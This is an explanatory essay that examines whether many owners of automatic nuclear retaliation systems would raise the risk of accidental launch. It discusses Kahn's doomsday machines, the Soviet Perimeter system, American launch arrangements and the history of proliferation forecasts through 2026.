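# Accidental launch by automatic retaliation systems in a world of many nuclear-style powers

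## The argument and the terms it uses

An automatic retaliation system is a machine that can order a nuclear counterattack from sensor data, with no human decision at that moment. It is attractive because it still works after an enemy has killed everyone entitled to give the order, but it may also fire when nobody has attacked. According to one argument, if thousands of actors each own such a machine, one will eventually fire by accident, which makes that world more dangerous than the Cold War, when two states held the great majority of the world's nuclear weapons.

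Suppose 3,000 states, companies and armed movements each own a weapon that can kill on the scale of a nuclear arsenal. The weapon need not be nuclear; it could be an engineered pathogen. Every owner fears a surprise attack by another, so a thousand of them connect their weapons to detectors (for flashes, tremors, radiation or a sudden loss of contact with the capital) and set the weapons to fire at the presumed attacker when the readings match a certain pattern. One night, a small earthquake and a severed cable produce that pattern in one country, although nobody has attacked it. The system fires and destroys a foreign city before most of the owner's government is awake.

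Each of the 3,000 is a nuclear-style power, which means any actor, state or not, that can kill on that scale with any weapon. The readings from the earthquake and the cable were a false alarm, a report of an attack that is not happening. Most false alarms do not lead to a launch, but this one led to an accidental firing, which is a launch by an automatic retaliation system when no attack has taken place.

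### Deterrence and retaliation

Deterrence means threatening an opponent with harm greater than anything it could gain by acting. Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of a second strike, a retaliatory attack by a state that has already been hit by nuclear weapons. The threat depends on enough weapons surviving the opening attack, or first strike, so nuclear states hide missiles in submarines, move them on trucks and bury them in hardened silos.

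Mutual assured destruction describes a situation in which two opponents both have a secure second strike. Whichever side attacks first, the other destroys it in return, so neither gains by starting. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that carrying out a nuclear threat against such an opponent would be irrational, which makes the threat hard to believe. Retaliation is open to a similar doubt, since firing back after the missiles have landed cannot undo the deaths. Automation is one way around this doubt, because a machine set to fire will do so whether or not anyone still sees a point in it.

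Mutual assured destruction also depends on how accurate missiles are and how quickly they arrive. Tegmark (2015) argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that it worked well while missiles were accurate enough to destroy a city but not a silo, because a first strike then left the victim's missiles intact. Better guidance put the silos at risk, and submarines allowed missiles to be launched from closer. Most silos lie within 2,000 km of an ocean, and a missile fired from that distance can arrive in 7 to 13 minutes.

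A state may fear decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. It could still have hundreds of working missiles but nobody left with the authority to fire them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even after such an attack. The American strategist Herman Kahn had earlier imagined the extreme version, a doomsday machine that would automatically destroy all human life when set conditions were met.

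The other fear is of losing the missiles themselves, and the usual answer to it is launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed. It is therefore not strictly a second strike. China seems to be moving toward launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably corroborate the alert. The United States and Russia already work this way, and require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone authorizes a launch.

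However short the time, these arrangements still have a human in the loop. Engineers and arms-control specialists use this term for a design in which no launch can occur without a person's decision at the time. Launch on warning leaves only minutes for that decision, while a fully automatic system removes it. Artificial intelligence has entered nuclear command systems in several ways, but Kristensen and Korda's working assumption is that it is still used mainly for support jobs such as maintenance and training simulators, and not for launch authority.

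### Accident, mistake and unauthorized use

For four minutes on 24 November 1961, officers of the US Strategic Air Command thought the United States might be under nuclear attack. A key electronic system had failed at the headquarters of North American air defence. The command alerted its stations worldwide, and crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs on to the runways. Only the President could start a missile countdown, and the commander did not call him because he suspected a signal failure. The British journal New Left Review reprinted this account from the *New York Times* in 1962, at the start of an essay on accidental war.

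If that episode had ended in a launch, people would have called it an accident, but the word covers several different events. Accidental use, in the narrow sense, means that a weapon launches or detonates through a fault or mishap, without anyone intending it. Unauthorized use is deliberate, but whoever is responsible, such as a rogue submarine crew or a thief, has no right to give the order. Mistaken use means that the right person gives a proper order for a false reason, typically because a warning system has reported missiles that do not exist. A launch in November 1961 would most likely have been mistaken use.

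Writers classify accidental war differently. Tegmark counts wars that begin through misunderstanding as accidental. New Left Review sorted accidental wars by cause, into human error, mechanical failure and political misunderstanding, and called it impossible to estimate the probability of any of them.

Automatic retaliation fits none of these categories well. In the case of the earthquake and the cable, the owner authorized the launch, perhaps years before, and the machine worked as designed. This resembles mistaken use, except that nobody holds the mistaken belief at the time. "Accidental firing" therefore has to cover any launch by such a system when there has been no attack, whether the cause is a broken sensor, a software fault or a forged signal. It does not cover a response to real incoming weapons, even if those weapons were launched in error. If one power's machine fires by accident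 and its victim's machine fires back, that counts as one accidental firing and one genuine retaliation.

### Who has nuclear weapons now

Nine states have nuclear weapons in 2026. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates of their warheads in January of that year. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes usable warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

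| State | First test | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none listed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
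| All nine | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, ready to launch at short notice, and nearly all of them are Russian or American. The other states commonly keep their warheads apart from their missiles. China stores most of its warheads separately, although a small number may now be with operational forces, and Pakistan is thought to keep all of its warheads in storage.

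These numbers are less certain than they look in a table. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea has perhaps 60 assembled warheads and, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), enough material for at least 30 more. Britain stopped publishing figures in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and its expiry ended the declarations that analysts used to check their estimates. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, regard only the American stockpile figure as based on "real" numbers.

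By the same tally, the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and most of the decline since then came in the 1990s. The total is still falling slowly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Meanwhile, the stockpile of usable warheads grew by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

The "two powers" of the argument are the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain, France and China had also tested weapons by 1964, and India tested a device in 1974, but the two superpowers' arsenals were far larger. Their leaders, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to prepare the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991. The American and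 Russian presidents repeated the sentence in Shenzhen in November 2026, this time joined by the Chinese president. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) records no plan for arms-control talks. Russia and the United States still own almost 86 per cent of all warheads.

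### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many actors, perhaps thousands, gain nuclear-style power.
2. Many of them automate retaliation.
3. Each automatic system has some chance, above zero, of firing by accident in any given year.
4. Those chances add up across actors and across years.
5. One accidental firing is a catastrophe.

Therefore a world of many nuclear-style powers is more dangerous than the two-power world of the Cold War.

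The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts of what actors will be able to acquire and how they will choose to use it. Premise 3 concerns the reliability of machines that nobody can test under real conditions. Premise 4 is a claim about probability, and premise 5 depends on both the weapon and how the other powers respond.

A 1962 essay in New Left Review made a similar argument. It argued that the probability of accidental war would multiply along with the number and destructiveness of the weapons, and that a growing number of nuclear powers would make matters worse. It cited a forecast by the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow that 12 countries would be able to make fissile material by 1965. But the essay described defective weapons as unlikely to start a war by themselves, and located the danger in fallible human judgement in charge of so much destructive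 power. The five-premise version locates the danger in machines that launch without human judgement. It also focuses on the number of owners, whereas the 1962 essay focused mostly on the number of weapons.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

This argument often combines two different conclusions. The weak claim is that in a world of many automatic systems, some accidental firing is likely eventually. The strong claim is that the risk per year in such a world exceeds the risk per year during the Cold War. Premises 1 to 4 are meant to support the weak claim, and premise 5 explains why it matters. The "therefore" in the conclusion, however, introduces the strong claim.

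Some invented figures show the gap. Suppose each of the thousand automatic systems from the opening case has a one in ten million chance per year of firing by accident, and that they fail independently of one another. The chance that at least one fires is then about one in 10,000 per year. If nothing ever changes, one will almost certainly fire eventually, so the weak claim holds, but the average wait is about 10,000 years. Now suppose the Cold War carried a one in 100 chance of nuclear war each year. An accidental firing would then be a hundred times less likely in any given year than nuclear war was during the Cold War. But if each system's chance of firing by accident were one in 10,000 per year, the chance that at least one fires would rise to nearly one in ten per year, well above the Cold War figure.

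All five premises are true in both versions. Premise 3 requires only that the failure rate be above zero, so the rate can be arbitrarily small. The Cold War appears only in the conclusion.

The strong claim therefore needs a comparison that the premises alone do not supply, and that comparison is harder to make than the invented figures suggest. It requires a yearly risk for the Cold War, and there is no agreed figure. Tegmark writes that the yearly chance of nuclear war is unknown and that estimates vary widely, although the record of close calls shows that it is not zero. The comparison also requires a common measure of harm, because one accidental firing by a small power and a full exchange between superpowers are both catastrophes but may differ enormously in the number of dead. And the Cold War figure has to include deliberate war as well as accidents, so the figure for the many-power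 world must include it too. Automatic retaliation is built to make deliberate attack rarer, and it might do so. But Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state that automates its nuclear threats may find them more useful for aggression, because its opponents are readier to believe them.

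## What a doomsday machine is and how close real systems have come

Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the doomsday machine to argue against it. By 1960 many people expected any nuclear war to be instant, total and unstoppable, and some of them thought this made the world safer because nobody would start one. Kahn pointed out that, by their reasoning, a deterrent improves as retaliation becomes more certain and more destructive, so the best possible deterrent would be a machine that kills everyone automatically. He then explained why no sensible government would buy one.

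### Three imagined devices

Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, asked readers to suppose that 10 billion dollars would buy a Doomsday Machine, a device able to destroy the earth. The United States would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from thousands of sensors around the country. If about five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. It would kill the Soviet leader who had ordered the attack along with everyone else. Kahn stressed this because most deterrents threaten a population and may leave its decision makers alive.

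He guessed in a footnote that a well-funded project could produce something close to the machine by 1970, for $10 billion to $100 billion. It would probably work by releasing huge amounts of radioactivity or by changing the climate, and some especially well-prepared groups might still survive.

The Doomsday Machine responds only to a nuclear attack on its owner. Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would also respond to lesser offences. The United States would feed the machine's computer information about world affairs and publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing every act the Soviet Union must not commit. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world.

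Kahn calls his last device the Suicide Pact Machine in his essay and the Homicide Pact Machine in *On Thermonuclear War*, his book from the same year, which Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The device is more an arrangement between two countries than a machine. Neither side builds shelters or missile defences, and the result is very close to mutual assured destruction. Kahn thought that NATO had half-intentionally followed such a policy and that the United States had nearly adopted it.

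### Six tests of a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. "Inexorable" means the enemy can neither destroy the deterrent nor talk its owner out of using it. "Persuasive" means the enemy understands and believes the threat. "Controllable" means people can still decide what happens after deterrence has failed.

The table applies these tests to all three devices. Kahn scored the two doomsday machines together and gave them high marks on every test except control. He did not score the Homicide Pact Machine test by test, so its column is an inference from his other remarks.

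| Test | Doomsday Machine | Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine | Homicide Pact Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Passes | Passes | Passes, but threatens only two countries |
| Inexorable | Passes | Passes | Weaker, because its forces must survive an attack |
| Persuasive | Passes | Passes, although its rules are ambiguous | Passes, if the enemy expects a response |
| Cheap | Passes | Passes | Weaker, because it needs full missile and bomber forces |
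| Non-accident prone | Better than real forces | Better than real forces, unless the computer misapplies a rule | Worse, because it involves many weapons and crews |
| Controllable | Fails | Fails | Fails less badly |

The doomsday machines do well on inexorability for two reasons. The electromagnetic signal that triggers them travels faster than the shock wave that might destroy them, and no one is present who could lose his nerve or feel pity. They are also simpler than a conventional retaliatory force, which needs many complicated parts to work together in the ruins of a country, something no one can rehearse.

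Simplicity also explains the favourable mark for accidents. Kahn thought the chance of an accidental or unauthorized triggering would be too high to accept, but lower than for the dispersed American forces of his day. Those forces included submarines, silo missiles and bombers on airborne alert, all with many crews and many buttons. A Doomsday Machine would have so few buttons that its designers could see where trouble might arise. If he was right, automating retaliation could make an accident less likely for each owner, which would weaken the case for premise 3. But he was judging an imaginary device with an unusually simple trigger, and he had no failure data. He also set aside coding errors, which he called "an important technical consideration".

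The mark is harder to defend for the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Kahn himself wrote that nobody could write an unambiguous list of offences, and that the first difference in interpretation would destroy the world. His accident test evidently covered malfunction and unauthorized use, but not a machine correctly applying a badly written rule.

### Why Kahn rejected a machine that rarely misfires

Kahn saw a problem with the machine even if accidents were unlikely, because deterrence can fail while the machine works perfectly. If an enemy leader miscalculates and five real bombs explode, the machine kills everyone on Earth, about three billion people in 1960, and nobody can intervene to stop it, even though the attack itself might have killed far fewer.

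Putting a person in charge of the trigger would not make the device acceptable either. Kahn doubted that the United States, NATO or even the Soviet Union would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the entire world. The objection is therefore to how much harm a single failure can do, as well as to automation.

Kahn believed that the United States and NATO would reluctantly contemplate one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed completely, but would hesitate over a system that made failure less likely and put ten times as many people at risk.

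A Doomsday Machine could make nuclear war less likely and still increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary forces leave a 2 in 100 chance of nuclear war each year and that such a war would kill 150 million people. The expected toll is then 3 million deaths per year. If a Doomsday Machine halves the chance of war but raises the toll of any war to 3 billion, the expected toll becomes 30 million deaths per year, ten times as high.

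Kahn had feared that some enthusiastic colonel would order a Doomsday Machine, but in two years of briefings he found that senior officers and officials rejected the idea. The exceptions were mostly scientists and engineers, who in his view cared too much about maximizing deterrence. He thought most leaders would rather concede to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. This is only Kahn's own account of his audiences, but it is evidence against the idea that states automate retaliation whenever doing so would strengthen deterrence.

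### What changes when several nations own one

That reassurance applied to two rich powers that were fairly satisfied with their position. Kahn expected trouble as soon as a second country acquired a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The Soviet Union would race to build its own and publish its own criminal code. Each code would probably open by forbidding the other side to own a doomsday machine, so the two codes would conflict before either country had done anything else. Some people would regard merely building such a machine as more provocative than an attack.

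Kahn worried more about the ambitions of other owners than about their number. He thought that within one to three decades, a country that wanted to overturn the existing order might become rich and skilled enough to build a Doomsday Machine. Many scientists expected the device to become much cheaper. *Time* reported that one physicist, W. H. Clark, considered near-doomsday bombs already disturbingly inexpensive and simple. Kahn thought an ambitious owner would probably use the machine as a shield while it attacked its neighbours, and destroy two or three cities of any large power that interfered. He considered an open threat to the whole world unlikely.

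Kahn's leading candidate was China. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts with commentary, says China turned out better than Kahn had feared and proposes Iran, Pakistan and North Korea instead. None of them is known to have built anything like a doomsday machine.

Kahn's essay does not work out what would happen if thousands of actors owned doomsday machines. For ordinary nuclear weapons, his impression, offered without a calculation, was that the "two-power" case seemed more controllable than the "N-power" case, and that less would be at stake if things went wrong. A second doomsday machine would add another trigger but could not increase the damage, because one machine already kills everyone.

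### How Perimeter worked

The known system closest to Kahn's machine is Perimeter, which some Russians called *Mertvaya Ruka*, or Dead Hand. The Soviet leadership approved its development in 1974 and deployed it in 1985, according to Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. The Soviets worried mainly about decapitation. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot based largely on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes their fear that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could destroy Moscow within six minutes. Missile crews were another weak point, because many officers who received a launch order in earlier exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm it. Perimeter avoided this problem by sending orders directly to the missiles.

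Bruce Blair, an American expert and former Minuteman missile launch officer, brought the system to wide attention. His newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The first, a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, carried a launch order to within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan. A large intercontinental missile then left one of those silos for a target area in Kamchatka.

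Blair's article and later accounts agree on most of the sequence.

1. **Activation.** Perimeter lies partly dormant until a high official or the General Staff, the top military body, switches it on in a crisis. In Blair's account, the General Staff does this by transmitting part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. **Detection.** Instruments measure ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
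3. **Loss of contact.** The system checks its communication links with the General Staff. If they still work, the normal chain of command keeps control.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If the links are dead, the power to launch passes to a crew in a protected bunker, over the heads of the usual commanders.
5. **Command rockets.** Small rockets take off with radio transmitters in place of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, which can fire without any action by local crews.

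Perimeter therefore required activation, signs of an explosion and a loss of contact at the same time. The earthquake and severed cable in the opening case might have mimicked the last two conditions, but they could not have activated the system.

Perimeter was milder than Kahn's Doomsday Machine in several ways. It was not permanently armed, and it was designed to launch the existing Soviet arsenal at enemy targets, whereas Kahn's machine is meant to kill everyone. Because Perimeter waited for actual explosions, it also depended less on early-warning radar and satellites than launch on warning does.

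### Did the last step need a human decision?

Blair wrote that Perimeter needed a small team present for "certain mechanical procedures" but was otherwise "totally automated". On his account, the only real decision was the General Staff's decision to activate the system, after which the electronics could form a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away. Blair based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials had corroborated key details.

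Hoffman described a less automatic system. In a 2009 radio interview quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, he said three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker would have had to decide whether to launch the command rockets. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who had worked on Perimeter, told Hoffman this crew was a "last layer of sanity". Yarynich believed the officers might refuse to launch even during a nuclear attack, because launching would be pointless with half the globe already destroyed.

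Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to press the button once it had completed the checklist. Thompson (2009) also relied on long interviews with Yarynich for his *Wired* article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, the colonel replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Later writers mostly side with Hoffman. Brown and Lewis call Perimeter semi-automatic, as does the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). In a study of accidental nuclear war, RAND calls it automated because it can launch without orders from national leaders at the time of launch, but such a system could still rely on a crew in a bunker. Beudot allows that a fully automatic mode may also exist.

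Hoffman and Thompson both drew on Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence still favours a crew with some power to refuse, because Yarynich, a named insider, described one, and Blair's version also puts people in the bunker. The two accounts may even describe the same men, with Blair describing their steps as mechanical and Yarynich saying they could decline to carry them out.

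Whether Perimeter belongs in the argument about accidental firing depends on this difference. If the officers could refuse, a human was still in the loop, and Perimeter was not strictly an automatic retaliation system. If Blair was right, it was automatic, but only after activation.

### The trouble with a secret machine

Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* explains that Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) borrowed its doomsday machine from Kahn. According to Slate, the Soviet machine in the film consists of some 50 hydrogen bombs jacketed in cobalt. They will explode if sensors detect a nuclear attack on Soviet soil, and the fallout will leave the earth uninhabitable for 93 years. No one can switch the machine off. One American bomber on an unauthorized mission is enough to trigger it, and the Americans learn of the machine only after the bomber is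 on its way. Dr. Strangelove, the President's science adviser, then tells the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine loses its whole point if its owner keeps it secret.

He is right where foreign enemies are concerned. A secret machine can still retaliate, but it cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it, so its owner runs the full risk of an accidental firing without gaining any deterrence.

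The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that Soviet officials were secretive by habit, worried that the United States might disable the system, and also meant it to restrain their own leaders, who could wait if retaliation was assured. Only the last reason gives a secret system any use as a deterrent, and it deters only the system's owners. Both superpowers had secret arrangements for retaliating after the loss of their leaders. Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, objects that this secrecy weakened deterrence of the attack the arrangements were meant to prevent.

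Some American officials knew enough by 1993 to confirm parts of Blair's account, but the knowledge did not spread far. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

Russia seems to have kept the system after the Cold War. Blair wrote in 1993 that it was on combat alert and that the Russians were spending lavishly to modernize it. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but "on lower alert", and Yarynich said that engineers were continually upgrading it, though he was no longer sure whether the final control was a button, a key or some other switch. *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (Clingendael Spectator, 2021) notes that Russia made a public announcement about Perimeter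 in 2011. In early 2020 The War Zone wrote that Russia was apparently still using it. None of these accounts shows whether the current version still has a crew that can refuse to launch.

### The American rocket system

The United States also prepared to send launch orders by rocket. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System was in service from 1963 to 1991. Each rocket carried a radio repeater that could broadcast a launch code while the rocket flew over the missile fields. The system used Blue Scout rockets at first and switched to modified Minuteman missiles in 1968.

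This hardware was very similar to Perimeter's last stage. The War Zone infers that the missiles could probably have received the broadcast code and launched even if the crews in the launch centres were dead. But a person still had to decide to send up the rocket, and no sensor reading or break in communications could launch it automatically.

The same distinction applies to today's Minuteman force. Crews must answer a prompt every six hours by sending the missiles a stand-down signal. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the equipment cuts them out of the launch sequence and starts accepting commands from elsewhere, such as an airborne command post. A missed prompt alone doesn't launch the missiles, because they still need a valid code from outside.

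The United States dealt with the danger of decapitation mainly by delegating authority to people. According to Blair, presidents authorized certain military commanders in advance to order nuclear retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in effect. The conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's, but meeting them only gave a commander permission to act and didn't launch a rocket. Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, which stretches the term, since a commander who doubted the evidence could choose not to retaliate.

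### A scale of automation

The scale below ranks real and imagined systems by how much control a person has at the time of launch, from most to least.

| Degree of automation | Who or what orders the launch | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automated warning | Leaders, after sensors report an attack | American and Soviet early-warning systems |
| Automated transmission | Leaders or commanders; machines then carry the order to the missiles | Emergency Rocket Communications System; present Minuteman back-up |
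| Delegated decision | Officers with advance authority, once set conditions hold | American pre-delegation; Perimeter as Hoffman and Yarynich describe it |
| Automatic after activation | A machine that leaders have switched on in a crisis | Perimeter as Blair describes it |
| Permanently automatic | A machine that is always switched on | Doomsday Machine; Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine; the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*; the system in the earthquake case |

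The Homicide Pact Machine has no fixed place on the scale because Kahn describes it by what would happen to the two populations, and either human commanders or an automatic system could carry out the retaliation. In the form closest to NATO policy, people gave the orders to retaliate.

Premise 2 of the argument requires systems that are either permanently automatic or automatic after activation. No public evidence shows that any state has built the first kind. Perimeter is the only serious candidate for the second, and whether it qualifies is disputed. If Premise 2 is true, thousands of future owners will go further than the Soviet Union is known to have gone at the height of its fear of decapitation.

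The scale shows where the authority to launch lies, which is only part of what makes a system safe. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that the problem is more complex than keeping a person in the loop. For example, in 1983 sunlight reflected from a cloud set off a false alarm in a Soviet warning satellite, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded it, according to a book excerpt in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. Petrov believed that most of his colleagues would have begun a war, yet the system would have been just as automated with one of them on duty.

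A system can become more automatic without any change to its hardware. In Blair's account, Perimeter could not launch anything by itself in peacetime, but a single message from the General Staff made it automatic. A peacetime count of the world's automatic retaliation systems would therefore miss every system of this type. Blair thought it impossible to know the risk that Perimeter would launch by accident, but he was sure that the risk rose in a nuclear crisis, which is when the General Staff would send the message.

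## Whether there could be thousands of nuclear-style powers

The argument's first premise is that many actors, perhaps thousands, will gain nuclear-style power. Since the 1950s, governments and scholars have forecast smaller numbers of nuclear powers, and most of those forecasts were still too high. The table compares six of them with what happened. Kennedy's figures come from *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2003) and *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). McNamara's come from declassified papers reproduced in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004). The others come from *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of such forecasts.

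| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, as a candidate | 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 nations with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | Five had tested a weapon |
| National Planning Association, a US research group | 1960 | 12 countries able to make a few plutonium bombs within five years | France and China tested by 1965, India in 1974 |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary | February 1963 | Eight possible new nuclear states by 1973 | Four of the eight built weapons, not all of them by 1973: China, India, Israel and South Africa |
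| Kennedy, as president | March 1963 | Possibly 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Six had tested a device by 1980 |
| Leonard Beaton, a British scholar | 1966 | 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | Nine nuclear states in 2026 |
| CIA | 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build explosives | Two of the ten did: Pakistan and South Africa |

Some of these forecasts were about what countries could do, and those may have been right. The mistake was to assume that a country able to build the bomb would want one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country physically able to build the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Yusuf thinks forecasters of that period put too much weight on technology and too little on intent.

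McNamara was more careful, rating how much each country wanted the weapon as well as how soon it could test one. He put Canada within one or two years of a first test, closer than any other newcomer except China, but rated its motivation "very low". Canada never built a bomb. When Kennedy spoke to the press a month later, he gave the alarming totals without the motivation ratings.

Forecasters were better at predicting which countries would build the bomb than when. According to Yusuf, every state that built it had appeared on their lists. Their dates were often wrong, and sometimes too late. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first device in August 1949, five days after American analysts had repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

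Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policy makers have shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future that shapes what they notice and limits the policies they consider. This is a reason to be suspicious of new forecasts of rapid spread, although past exaggeration doesn't prove the next forecast wrong.

### What kept the number down

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Much of the basic physics has been public for decades, so governments concentrate on controlling the plants and the material.

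Sweden and Switzerland stopped their nuclear programmes early because development was so expensive, according to Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary whose talk Air & Space Forces Magazine covered. But even a poor country can afford a small arsenal. Defence24's *A race run in the shadows* cites an estimate that North Korea spent $656 million on nuclear weapons in 2025, less than a hundredth of the American figure of $69.2 billion. Many states and large companies could afford that much per year, but they would also need to get the fissile material.

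Allies of the United States had less reason to pay for their own bomb because Washington had promised to defend them. American analysts judged in 1960 that European countries able to build one would hold back as long as they trusted that promise. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, counts such promises among three main barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. The other two are international treaties and harsh penalties for governments caught trying to build a bomb.

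The most important treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promise to reduce their arsenals gradually. A member can leave if it gives the other members and the UN Security Council advance notice and its reasons. But Зеркало.az's *Европа на пороге нового ядерного расчёта* points out that leaving could bring sanctions, diplomatic isolation and an end to civilian nuclear cooperation.

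In a 1985 memorandum that Lavoy quotes, American intelligence analysts concluded that the main change had been in what governments wanted. They wrote that the incentives to build the bomb had turned out weaker than people once thought, while the costs had risen and the expected gains had shrunk. In a declassified estimate that the National Security Archive (2005) summarises, earlier analysts judged that treaties and test bans could restrain a nuclear programme but could not stop a determined government from starting one.

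The number of nuclear powers has stayed low partly because capable countries chose to go without the bomb, so it could rise if they changed their minds. Hannan, in *How we learned to stop worrying and love the Bomb*, notes that more countries have abandoned nuclear programmes than have developed the bomb. He also claims that 186 of the world's 195 states are technologically unable to make warheads, but South Africa, one of the 186, built six bombs before ending its programme in 1989 and dismantling them.

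### The possible newcomers in 2026

Several countries are now discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons, mostly because they doubt American protection or fear a neighbour. In August 2026, just after President Trump cut joint military exercises with South Korea, a Gallup Korea poll found 65 per cent of South Koreans in favour of having their own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent against. The same month, his administration sent Congress an agreement that would open the way for Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium for its own reactors. The journalist W. J. Hennigan, whose article appears in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026), expects the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey to ask for similar terms. Being able to enrich reactor fuel removes the largest technical obstacle to building a bomb, though other steps remain.

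In Iran, officials and clergy are openly calling for a bomb after American and Israeli attacks. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, but he died in the fighting in February. TSN's *Союзник Путіна виходить з-під контролю*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, describes pressure on the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Poland's president has said his country should develop its own nuclear potential, although that could mean hosting American weapons or having more say in NATO's nuclear planning. Hannan adds Japan, Taiwan, Ukraine and Australia to the list.

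Some countries may rely on protection from a new partner. HK01's *沙特土耳其借巴基斯坦核傘自保 法國推「前沿威懾」爆核擴散隱憂* reports that Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in August 2026, and that eight European countries have agreed to discuss a wider role for French nuclear weapons. Scott Harold, a political scientist at RAND, thinks such protection may persuade some countries not to build their own weapons, but that those that come to doubt their protector may build them after all.

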